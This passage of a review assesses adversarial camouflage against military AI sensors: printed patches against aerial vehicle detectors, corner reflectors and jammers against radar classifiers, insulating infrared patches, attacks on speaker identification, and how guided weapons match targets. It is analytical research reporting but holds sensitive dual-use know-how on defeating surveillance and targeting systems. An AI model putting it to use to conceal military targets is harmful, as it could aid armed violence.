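Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit outdoors in the RAND trial. They drove a Jeep Wrangler through dense foliage and open high desert while a professional photographer filmed it from a drone at heights up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. All three detectors used the Faster R-CNN design but were trained on different images, two on overhead images of towns and suburbs and one on drone images of a Humvee in a desert. The attack was white-box, meaning the patches were designed with full access to the detectors, which is the most favourable condition for an attacker.

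In the team's digital test, which used images from the detectors' training collections, detection fell nearly to zero. Outdoors, the patches disrupted the detectors only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not distinguish the patterns from higher up.

Even at 100 feet, the detectors picked up the Jeep in the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, but they split it into two objects instead of drawing one box round it. A scoring program counts that as an error, but an analyst reviewing the detections would still find the Jeep. The RAND report gives no detection rates for the outdoor footage, so it is unclear how often the patches did better.

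The detectors were also poorly matched to the scene. None had a "Jeep" category, and one often labelled the Jeep a building, although all three located it in most frames when it carried no patch. A patch computed on pictures of suburban streets may have little effect on how a detector responds to a Jeep in scrubland, so some of the failure outdoors could come from the change of scenery rather than from printing or distance. Still, the failure depended sharply on height, which suggests that resolution was a major cause.

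Hartnett and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their technical paper. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the paper found that the attack was substantially harder to carry out against overhead detectors than under the conditions of earlier studies, and that the real threat may be lower than those studies suggested. Hartnett and all four co-authors also worked on the RAND report, so the two publications should not count as independent confirmation.

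Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker facing real surveillance aircraft would need patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that seldom move. They compared their drone with an aircraft at 25,000 feet observing from 250 kilometres away. The estimate is rough, since such an aircraft would carry a far longer lens than a small drone and might record a vehicle in similar detail. But even with a longer lens, the camera would view the ground at an angle of less than 2 degrees, and a 2-metre panel on a roof would appear about 6 centimetres deep. The attacker would have to put the pattern on the side of the vehicle and know which side would face the aircraft.

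### A trial in which the patches worked

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, reported much better results with real cars. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the level at which RAND's patches stopped working. One design was a sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres for the roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, placed on the ground around three sides of the car.

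The team attacked YOLOv3, which it had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. Without patches, the detector gave the cars in the published examples objectness scores above 0.9. Roof patches lowered the scores of two cars to 0.32 and 0.40, and strips on the ground lowered the score of another to 0.29. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss all three cars. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would recover them but also produce more false alarms.

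Du's trial differed from RAND's in several ways that favoured Du's patches. Before computing the patches, Du's team took 780 photographs of the side street and 500 of the car park, from the same heights at which it later tested the printed patches. The software could therefore adapt each patch to one place, one height and a narrow range of angles. It rotated the patches by no more than 20 degrees either way, whereas the Dutch team that tried to hide parked aircraft had used every angle. The detector also worked well in both scenes. In RAND's trial, the Jeep drove through varied terrain while the drone changed height and position, and two of the three detectors had not been trained on desert scenes.

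The cameras may explain more of the contrast than the training pictures, since one of RAND's detectors was trained on the same collection of overhead car images as Du's. Du's team flew a drone camera with interchangeable lenses, while RAND used ordinary high-definition video, so Du's patches may have covered more pixels at 60 metres than RAND's did at 30. The teams also judged success differently. Du's team measured how far a score fell, while RAND's checked whether the detector still drew a correct box around the Jeep.

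Du's trial is good evidence that a printed sheet can suppress a detector when the sheet's designer knows the detector, the place and the viewpoint. An army defending a fixed site might know the place, but it cannot choose the height of an enemy drone. A satellite's viewpoint is more predictable, and Du and colleagues present their results as a threat to satellite image analysis. To test the effects of weather and seasons, they added artificial rain, snow, fog and autumn colours to their pictures. But the pictures were taken from heights of 40 and 60 metres. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, their roof sheet would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, and each strip would be narrower than one pixel.

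### On the roof or around the car

A crew can drive into a pattern on the ground without altering the vehicle, but the protection ends when the vehicle drives away. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* that patterns around a target worked in the physical world and transferred well between aerial detectors. They reasoned that detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings, so changing the surroundings could hide the object without covering it.

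In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared a roof patch, strips on three sides of the car, and strips on two sides. They attacked YOLOv3 with full knowledge of the model. In the digital test, strips on three sides lowered the objectness score by an average of 86 per cent, the roof patch by 73 per cent, and strips on two sides by 67 per cent.

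The ranking changed outdoors, where the physical results cover only the roof patch and the three-sided strips. These results give the average score with the pattern as a percentage of the average score without it. For cars parked in the sun on the side street, the figures were 25 and 29 per cent with the roof patch, and 43 and 75 per cent with the strips. If the untreated car scored 0.9, the 75 per cent result would mean a score of about 0.67, still a clear detection at the usual threshold.

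Woo and Lee suggest that the effect of strips on the ground depends on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors or a change of viewpoint can disrupt it. A roof patch moves with the car. The strips' small size in the image may be another reason. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a 20-centimetre strip is less than 4 pixels wide, while the roof sheet covers about 21 by 15 pixels.

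The reversal also depends partly on the measure. In the same digital test, the roof patch lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the AP score averaged over object classes, from 56 per cent to 6.0 per cent, and the three-sided strips lowered it to 7.5 per cent. By that measure, the roof patch was already slightly more effective before anyone printed it. Woo and Lee's finding on weather also depends on the measure. They conclude that training a patch on artificial rain, fog and snow does not help, because patches trained this way lowered the detector's scores less. But mAP fell further with the weather-trained patches in all three arrangements, which supports the opposite conclusion.

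Woo and Lee's physical measurements are probably not independent of Du's, so the two papers are best treated as reporting one physical trial. Woo and Lee describe the filming as part of their study, but the caption of their physical results cites Du and colleagues, and the scenes, heights and patch sizes are the same. Woo and Lee's measurements cover 7,351 frames, just under five minutes of video. In shade, the roof patch left 20 to 26 per cent of the score. On parked cars in direct sun, it left 25 to 75 per cent. The patches were on coated paper, so glare may have washed out some of the colours, although the results do not establish that this caused the difference.

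Woo and Lee also found that some smoothing made a pattern more effective. They varied the penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels while computing the three-sided strips. With no penalty, the strips lowered the detector's score by only 33 per cent in the digital test. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to 81 per cent, but a very heavy one cut it to 47 per cent. This is probably because the program shrinks every picture before the detector processes it, which removes fine speckles even in a test without a camera but preserves more of a smoother pattern.

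### Comparing a pattern with an ordinary sheet of the same size

Like the Dutch team, Woo and Lee used random patterns of the same size as controls in their digital test. A random sheet on the roof lowered mAP from 56 to 20 per cent, and a computed one lowered it to 6 per cent. Simply covering the roof thus accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost with the computed sheet.

Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns. Their objectness scores support this, falling by 29 per cent with the random roof sheet and 73 per cent with the computed one, but their mAP figures for the roof do not. The outdoor results include no random sheet, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the roof.

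For every model in their simulation, Shrestha and colleagues compared the computed decal with a control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. They tested both on a box truck and two pickups that they had not used to design the decal. The thirteen test conditions were ten different models, plus CLIPSeg with three different written prompts. Four of the models were detectors, and the others mark the area that a vehicle occupies. The table gives a representative selection of the results, as the share of vehicles that a model found without the decal but missed with it. "Screen colours" means a palette of evenly spaced colours that a monitor can show, and "printer colours" means a palette that the team measured on a real printer.

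| Model | Output | Ordinary decal | Computed, screen colours | Computed, printer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | boxes | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | boxes | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| FCOS | boxes | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| YOLOv8n | boxes | 3.7% | 6.3% | 4.1% |
| SegFormer-B0 | marked area | 0.1% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| DeepLabv3 | marked area | 17.3% | 66.7% | 76.8% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | marked area | 32.6% | 56.2% | 43.3% |

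The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against any of the four detectors, including RetinaNet, which the team had full access to while designing the decal. Most of the 5.3 per cent success rate against FCOS came from having something stuck on the roof, so reporting that figure alone would overstate the pattern's effect.

The larger numbers for the other models may overstate the decal's effect. DeepLabv3 found only 27 per cent of the vehicles without the decal, so there were few detections to remove. CLIPSeg, which looks for whatever the user describes in words, lost a third of the vehicles to an ordinary marking. Against a model like that, a standard stencilled marking might work nearly as well as a computer-designed pattern.

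The results for detectors may also understate what a determined attacker could do. The decal had to resemble a cargo marking, use few colours and survive blurring, which cut the values the software could adjust from 196,608 to 1,386. The team had also trained the detectors on pictures from the same simulated city, so these detectors were better prepared for the scene than two of RAND's three were for the desert. The Dutch patches for parked aircraft, which had no such restrictions on appearance, outperformed random noise by a far wider margin than the decal did.

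Much of the weakness came from using one decal for every vehicle and every height. For 24 overhead views, Shrestha's team also computed a separate pattern for each picture, with no limit on colours. SegFormer-B0 lost the vehicle every time, and on average 47 per cent of its vehicle pixels outside the decal disappeared. A general-purpose pattern with the same freedom of colour removed only 6.5 per cent outside the decal, and the printable one 3 per cent. A published picture in which a whole truck seems to vanish around a small patch may therefore show a pattern made for that picture alone, whereas a crew has to choose its decal before it knows where the camera will be.

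### Printer colours and the scale-model test

Most designers of printable patches penalise colours outside a standard list. Shrestha and colleagues instead measured which colours their own printer could reproduce. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared the scan with the original colours. The printed colours were 46 per cent less saturated on average, so a bright digital pattern would have lost much of its contrast on paper. The team then limited the software to colours the printer had produced.

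Restricting the pattern to printer colours did not consistently weaken the attack. Across three runs with each palette, printer colours worked better against three of the six fixed-category segmentation models, including SegFormer-B0 and DeepLabv3. They worked worse against CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors, and the remaining comparisons showed no clear difference.

The team suspected that duller colours had forced the software to use coarser shapes, which survive better at a distance, but tests with eleven more decals did not support this. Neither brighter colours nor a larger palette made a consistent difference. But three palettes that differed from the printer's mainly in hue had success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent against SegFormer-B0, so a designer cannot assume that another printer or batch of paint will produce an equally effective pattern.

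For the physical test, the team put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above, indoors and on a driveway. A small model close to the camera can cover as many pixels as a full-size truck farther away, because an object's size in the image depends on its length divided by its distance. The team took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair with and without the decal, and ran the RetinaNet detector on them. In 21 pairs, the model appeared as large as a full-size vehicle would from 19 to 63 metres up, the range used in the simulation. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in every photograph from those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

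Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove that the true rate is zero. If a decal works with probability p each time, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹. The highest value of p for which that chance is still at least 5 per cent is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133$$

The physical success rate could therefore be as high as 13.3 per cent, just above the 12.1 per cent that the team's simulation had predicted for views from nearly overhead. At a true rate of 12.1 per cent, all 21 attempts would fail about 7 per cent of the time. The test detected no transfer from simulation to print, but it was too small to show that the printed decal did worse than the simulated one. For RetinaNet itself, the simulated rate over all views was only about 5 per cent, and at that rate a third of such tests would produce no successes.

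Even the 13.3 per cent limit is probably too low, because the formula treats the 21 photographs as independent trials. The photographs were taken from only seven camera positions and showed two model vehicles. If each camera position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent.

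The decal succeeded once, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. The team left that photograph out of the calculation because of its distance, but the result fits the simulation and RAND's footage, where the effect was strongest close up. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would need about 100 pairs of photographs, and they warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. Die-cast metal reflects light differently from a truck, and the toy was photographed without haze or aircraft vibration.

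### From single photographs to video

A short formula gives Zhang and colleagues' figure of one detection every 3.3 seconds for a pattern that works in 99 per cent of frames. With f frames per second and a success rate of p in each frame, the average time between detections is

$$T=\frac{1}{f(1-p)}$$

Assuming 30 frames per second, a detector that finds the vehicle in one frame out of every hundred finds it on average every 3.3 seconds. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in that time. If detections are independent between frames, the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and the chance for a minute is about one in 70 million.

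All of these figures treat the frames as independent, which is doubtful given the evidence on viewpoint. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, success depended strongly on height and viewing angle, and neither changes much in the thirtieth of a second between frames. In their physical test, the camera's position mattered more than which photograph the team used. The detector's score fell by an average of 0.15 at one of the seven positions and hardly at all at the other six.

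Suppose instead that the pattern still fails in 1 per cent of frames, but each result lasts ten seconds (an illustrative guess), until the drone has moved enough to change the view. A minute then contains six independent trials, and the chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.99⁶, or 94 per cent. On average, the vehicle is exposed for ten seconds once every 17 minutes.

Real footage probably falls between these two cases. Camera noise and compression can push a score near the threshold above or below it from one frame to the next, while the effects of a change in viewing angle last longer. Clustered failures also put the crew at risk, because tracking software may dismiss a single detection as a false alarm, but ten seconds of failure would give it 300 consecutive frames to confirm and follow the target.

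The assumption matters most for a nearly perfect pattern, which none of the outdoor trials produced. In Shrestha's simulation, the decal succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 69 per cent of views from almost overhead at heights of up to 30 metres. Even if each result lasted ten seconds, a vehicle with that decal would have about an 11 per cent chance of staying hidden for a minute. At heights of 30 to 40 metres, the decal's success rate was 18 per cent, which would reduce that chance to about one in 30,000.

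## Radar, heat cameras and combined sensors

A painted pattern reflects some colours of sunlight and absorbs others, so it affects only sensors that record sunlight. Armies also watch the ground with radar and heat cameras, partly because both work at night. A roof sheet that hides a truck from a drone's ordinary camera may leave the truck visible to a heat camera on the same drone.

### What radar and heat cameras record

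Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own microwaves, so it works in darkness and through cloud and smoke. Many researchers use MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten vehicle types. The US military made the images in the 1990s with radar waves about 3 centimetres long. A coat of paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, and green and brown paint behave almost identically at this wavelength, so the echo comes from the steel underneath. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but Zhang and colleagues at RAND consider it too expensive to be likely on ground vehicles.

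Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, set out how the image forms. The radar flies along a straight path and sends out a series of identical pulses. An echo from an object at distance r comes back after a time

$$\tau=\frac{2r}{c}$$

where c is the speed of light, so the delay gives the distance. Two objects at the same distance return their echoes together, but as the radar flies on, its distance from each one changes differently. Software compares the echoes from the whole path, adds together those that belong to the same spot on the ground, and makes that spot brighter when the total is larger. Each pulse sweeps through a band of frequencies, and a wider band separates distances more finely. With bandwidth B the limit is about c/2B, or 25 centimetres for MSTAR's 591 megahertz.

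A smooth surface that faces away from the radar deflects the pulse and looks dark. Metal plates that meet at right angles reflect the pulse back and look bright, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing direction. A trained analyst can tell vehicles apart in such images, but most people can't, which makes it tempting to give the work to AI. Lemeire and colleagues point out that an attacker's changes to a radar image hardly need to look natural if few people can read it.

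A heat camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. Each square metre of surface radiates

$$M=\varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily the surface radiates. Ordinary paints have similar emissivities whatever their colour, so a bold pattern at an even temperature almost vanishes. It may reappear in strong sun, because dark areas warm up more than light ones, but then the contrast depends on the weather. To control it, the attacker has to change the surface's temperature or emissivity. A patch at 37 °C gives off about 14 per cent more radiation than one at 27 °C.

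### Corner reflectors on vehicles

Altering a radar image from the ground means changing the energy that reaches the radar's receiver. The cheapest tool for this is a corner reflector, three metal plates joined like the corner of a box. A pulse that enters it bounces off the plates and goes back the way it came. Engineers describe the strength of an echo by a radar cross-section, an area that can be far larger than the object itself. For square plates with sides of length a, and a wavelength λ, its peak value is

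$$A_{\max}=\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

A reflector 30 centimetres on a side has a radar cross-section of about 300 square metres at MSTAR's wavelength, and doubling the sides would multiply that by sixteen. Zhang and colleagues put the cross-section of a reflector one foot wide at 500 square metres, large enough to obscure nearby objects.

The RAND team tested these reflectors in a simulation. It trained the RetinaNet detector to find and classify vehicles in an existing dataset that places MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes. The detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 57 per cent. Adding a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle cut this to 32 per cent, while scattering reflectors at random over the scene left it at 57. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its mAP was 56 per cent.

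These figures measure identification as well as detection. An answer counted as correct only if it had both an accurate box and the right vehicle type, so a T-72 tank that the detector found but called a T-62 was an error. Some of the fall from 57 to 32 per cent may therefore come from vehicles that were found but misidentified. RAND reports the recovery to 56 per cent only for reflectors at the centre of the vehicle, and an attacker who learned of the retraining could move them.

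RAND also tried every possible reflector position on a few images and found that several reflectors worked best when placed close together near one vehicle. It still judged the tactic a poor one, because a very bright point suggests a man-made object, simple software can find it without AI, and the other side may respond by sending a camera. Reflectors large enough to cover a whole vehicle might hide what it is, but they would be hard to move with it.

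An attacker with a transmitter can add noise or false objects anywhere in a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) scene if it tracks the radar accurately enough. This would deceive people as well as software, so RAND saw no reason for such an attacker to settle for a signal that fools only AI. It concluded that AI adds no practical weakness to SAR beyond those that radar already has.

### Edited images and simulated objects

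Academic papers on SAR report much higher success rates than RAND's, mostly from editing the finished image. An attacker would have to break into the system to do this, as with a camera's images, so *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) proposes placing a few reflecting objects near the target instead.

In one of the newest pixel attacks, described in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai darkened parts of ships in radar images by a computed amount. With full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv5, they cut its mAP from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent on 100 test images. An older kind of patch cut it only to 64.0 per cent, but the comparison favours the new method because it used each ship's known position, while the older patches were placed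 at random.

The attack also hid fewer ships than one might infer from the fall in mAP. The share of ships the detector missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, so it still found most of them. False alarms rose from about one per 23 images to one per image. Where analysts review only positive detections, those false alarms would lead them to scenes the attacker wants them to skip.

The Fudan team suggests that a jammer could do the same thing, but it did not build or simulate one. Darkening a ship this way is harder than brightening it, because the jammer's signal has to cancel part of the real echo, with its peaks arriving at the same time as the echo's troughs. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, if the signal is as strong as the echo, an error of about 5 millimetres in its path length is enough to undo the cancellation.

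Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated the jamming signal in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a paper submitted in 2025. Their software adjusts the signal's strength, position, spread and phase, adds it to a vehicle's echo and forms a new image from the sum. On the MSTAR dataset, it fooled six classifiers in 91 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 99 per cent for a small radar network to 71 per cent for Swin Transformer, a newer design. The altered images fooled classifiers the team had not tuned them against in at most 76 per cent of cases. The method needs the radar's technical settings and the original image, but a real jammer would have to transmit before that image existed.

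Corner reflectors need no power or timing, but they must face the radar. Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew where the radar would be, which is optimistic given that one company, ICEYE, had 48 radar satellites in orbit by June 2025. Lemeire's team, funded by the US Air Force's research office, dropped this assumption. It placed four simulated reflectors on and around each vehicle, facing four directions a quarter-turn apart, and searched for the positions and tilts that worked best on average over many viewing directions, the same approach that produced the turtle.

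The table gives the share of correctly recognised MSTAR vehicles that the classifier got wrong once the reflectors were in place.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing direction | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4, random positions and tilts | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | Correct to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
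| 1, optimised | Exact direction | Up to 99.2% |

The gap between 7.4 and 69.1 per cent is good evidence that the computed arrangement matters, and RAND's results with randomly scattered reflectors support the same conclusion. The four-reflector arrangements also worked against some classifiers other than the one they were computed on. Arrangements computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet in 76.9 per cent of cases, but fooled a third network much less often.

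Here too, an attack counted as a success if the classifier gave any wrong answer. The classifier received a small image centred on a vehicle and chose among ten types, so it could not report that no vehicle was present. Lemeire's team also had to choose how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle, because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale. The team did not model a hull blocking a reflector or echoes bouncing between the two. Small placement errors could also matter. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) found that its simulated reflecting points were stable only within a fairly narrow range, and were more sensitive to shifts towards or away from the radar than to shifts along the radar's path.

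MSTAR may make these attacks look more effective than they would be against a military system. All its pictures of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different directions, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which fools classifiers by slightly warping the image, reports that they focused more on the background than on the target. Such a classifier can score above 99 per cent in the laboratory and still be easy to fool. An army's own system, trained on vehicles in many places, might be harder to fool, but nobody has published that comparison for the attacks described here.

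Researchers in this field often call an attack "physical" when they have only simulated it with a physically realistic reflector or jammer. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a SAR system. By contrast, researchers have filmed printed adversarial patches from the air.

### Patches that change heat

Infrared attacks have advanced further because researchers can quickly test a patch by wearing it in front of a heat camera. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes two early experiments. In one, people held a board with light bulbs in computed positions, which lowered the detector's performance by 34 per cent. In the other, they wore a pattern resembling a QR code, which lowered performance by 65 per cent. To design this pattern, the software repeated a small tile across a large sheet, cut pieces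 from it at random and bent them as cloth bends, so that the pattern would work whichever part of the garment faced the camera.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that bulbs and heating films need a power supply and careful control. They are also easy to notice in ordinary light. Passive materials avoid both problems. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) attached pieces of insulation to people and vehicles, which blocked the heat behind them and left cool patches in the infrared image. Because the insulation's colour is irrelevant, the software designs only the patch's outline and position, and it penalises scattered shapes so that someone can cut the patch out. The patch took half an hour to make. In physical tests from various distances and angles, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against both pedestrian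 and vehicle detectors.

That is a better physical result than any of the printed patches achieved from the air, but the attackers had the advantage of knowing the detector's internal workings. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) classes the bulb board, the QR suit and the insulating patches as white-box attacks, which require this knowledge, and considers them impractical for that reason. Its own method works without it. The method hides hot or cold blocks inside a person's clothing, covering the front, side and back.

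Military vehicles pose a further problem because their temperature changes, while a computed shape works at a certain contrast between the patch and the surface around it. A tank that has just stopped has a hot engine deck, but after a night in the open the deck may be no warmer than the insulation on it. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse*, earlier methods did not fully meet the requirements for a practical infrared attack, which are to work on different targets, use temperatures that someone can produce, and survive bending and folding.

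Distance limits heat patches at least as much as printed ones, because heat cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras. From a height of 100 metres, a heat camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view covers 73 metres of ground, or about 11 centimetres per pixel. A patch 30 centimetres wide would be less than three pixels across, too few to show much of an outline. The infrared attack that the Dutch researchers tested at 1,000 to 4,500 metres avoided this limit only because it was digitally overlaid on the video. To work against a drone at those distances, an insulating patch would have to cover much of the vehicle, which would make it close to an ordinary thermal blanket.

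### One patch for two cameras

Many surveillance systems pair a visible-light camera with a heat camera. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* that this pairing defeats attacks designed for only one of the cameras. They therefore based their patch on shape, which both cameras can record. A heat camera doesn't record a patch's colours, but it can record its outline if the patch is cooler than the person wearing it. Their software starts with a simple outline and moves its edge, keeping it smooth enough to cut. At each step it compares the scores from both detectors to avoid producing a patch that defeats only one.

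*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) combines a poster with a coloured pattern like a QR code, to fool the visible-light detector, and a cold patch stuck to it, to fool the infrared one. The combined patch evaded both detectors in physical trials at varied distances, angles and postures. The paper describes robustness as a remaining weakness of earlier attempts.

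These results make part of RAND's argument out of date. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to a single type of sensor and that a system with several would probably defeat them. That no longer holds for a visible-light camera paired with a heat camera, at least when the target is a person on foot, but it still seems to hold for a camera paired with radar. An outline cut from insulation has little effect on a radar echo, and a corner reflector that confuses a radar classifier creates a bright point where the system can aim its camera.

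### Intercepted voices

RAND's hypothetical search for a valuable enemy object used intercepted speech as a third source. An army that records thousands of radio conversations may use AI to transcribe them and identify known speakers. The enemy wants to defeat that software while keeping its messages understandable to its own listeners. RAND excluded encryption from the test.

The team compared one computed attack with three crude ones on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. A public speaker-identification model from 2020 named the right person 82 per cent of the time on untouched recordings. The computed attack, Carlini-Wagner, adds static too faint for people to notice, and it lowered accuracy to 70 per cent. Turning down the volume lowered it to 75 per cent, and adding ordinary static lowered it to 56 per cent. Reducing the sampling rate by only 10 per cent, which listeners did not notice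 either, had the largest effect, lowering accuracy to 32 per cent.

RAND concludes that the simple methods work better, but the comparison was unfair because the team tested the computed attack, Carlini-Wagner, on a model that identifies speakers. The attack targets transcription, and it succeeded every time against the transcription system it was designed for, which transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". A more serious weakness is that the attack stopped working once the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. The radio link added so much noise that the software could not transcribe even the unaltered speech properly.

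When RAND plotted statistical features of the recordings, the crudely altered ones (quiet, noisy or slowed) formed separate groups, while the computed ones were much harder to tell from normal speech. A defender could weaken the best of the crude attacks by training its model on recordings at several sampling rates.

A later attack, FAKEBOB, removes some of the obstacles. It needs only the model's answers, and Zhang and colleagues cite success rates of 70 to 100 per cent when the audio is played through the air and 34 to 68 per cent on models it was not designed for. Those tests were usually done in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. RAND nevertheless thought that voice attacks might be approaching military usefulness, and was more worried about them than about attacks on cameras or radar. The speech models tested date from 2020 and 2021, so the percentages should not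 be applied to current ones.

### When several sensors help

The benefit of a second or third sensor depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose three sensors each detect a real target 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. These invented figures illustrate what an attacker gains by completely defeating one sensor.

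| The system reports a target when | Target found, no attack | Target found, one sensor defeated | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 99.2% | 96.0% | 14.3% |
| At least two detect it | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0.7% |
| All three detect it | 51.2% | 0% | 0.01% |

Under the first rule, defeating one sensor achieves almost nothing, but analysts get a false alarm in one of every seven empty scenes. Under the last rule, fooling one sensor is enough to hide the target. A majority vote falls between the two, and an army short of analysts would lean towards it.

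RAND doubts that a majority vote among sensors is safe, because their errors may not be independent. Something unusual for one sensor can be unusual for the others too. RAND cites a March 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. By RAND's reading, two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed as well.

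The car's software made this worse. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, it changed its label for the woman at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a running record of every object and matches new detections to those records by position, regardless of label. Uber later made a similar change, which, according to the accident investigation, would have prevented the collision.

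Such a record would make it harder for adversarial camouflage to hide a vehicle. If radar has followed something along a road for a minute and the camera system then detects nothing there, the disagreement is a reason to ask a person to look. RAND suggests applying the same principle to a single camera by resizing each picture and passing the versions to models trained at different scales. A patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. But no attacker was involved in the Uber accident, and RAND did not test a combined system against an attack, so its case for fusion rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

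Fusion also requires all the sensors to look at the same place. In practice, a wide-area sensor often searches first, and a sharper one examines only what the first has found, so an attacker who defeats the first sensor avoids the second. Cloud can leave a satellite operator with radar alone, and a cheap attack drone may carry only one camera. In each case, one missed detection is enough to hide the target.

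## Blinding or redirecting guided weapons

A pattern can mislead a guided weapon only if the weapon uses an image to find its target, and many don't. Guided weapons find their targets in four main ways, and one weapon may use two of them in turn.

### How weapons find their targets

Many missiles and long-range drones fly to a set of coordinates. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates the weapon's position from radio signals, and an inertial unit covers gaps in the signal by measuring the weapon's turns and accelerations. No sensor on board observes the target, so camouflage has no effect during the flight. It could help only before launch, by keeping a drone or satellite from finding the target and supplying the coordinates.

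Some missiles use scene matching, including the land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, it flies to a set location by GPS, then uses an infrared seeker to look for a match with a preloaded image. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match, so changing the target's appearance can stop an attack, but only in the last part of the flight.

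Other weapons carry a tracker, software that follows one object from frame to frame after an operator has locked onto it. This appears to be how some Ukrainian attack drones fly the last stretch on their own once the pilot has confirmed the target. The tracker stores a small image of the target when the operator locks on. A pattern already painted on a tank becomes part of that image, and a bold one might even make the tank easier to follow. A pattern is more likely to work if the crew reveals it after lock-on.

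Finally, a weapon can carry a detector and select its own target. *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) describes weapons that strike on the basis of a generalised "target profile", so the person who launches them does not choose, or even know, the specific target. If the profile is a detector trained on camera images, adversarial camouflage could matter from the moment the weapon starts searching until it commits to a target. This case most resembles the experiments with printed patterns. But the ICRC's later *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists missiles, radars and warships as the targets against which armed forces already use autonomous weapons, and paint has no effect on a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions.

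### Matching a stored image

The classic method of scene matching is correlation, which measures how closely the light and dark areas of two images agree. If the stored image has pixel values a, and the view from the weapon has pixel values b, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average brightnesses. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated images give about 0.

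Suppose a stored image has four pixels with the values (9, 9, 1, 1). Their average is 5, so they differ from it by (4, 4, −4, −4). If someone covers half of the bright area, the weapon's camera records (9, 1, 1, 1), which has an average of 3 and differences of (6, −2, −2, −2). Multiplying the two sets of differences pixel by pixel and adding the results gives 24 − 8 + 8 + 8 = 32. Dividing this by the denominator, 8 × 6.93 or about 55.4, gives a correlation of about 0.58, down from 1.

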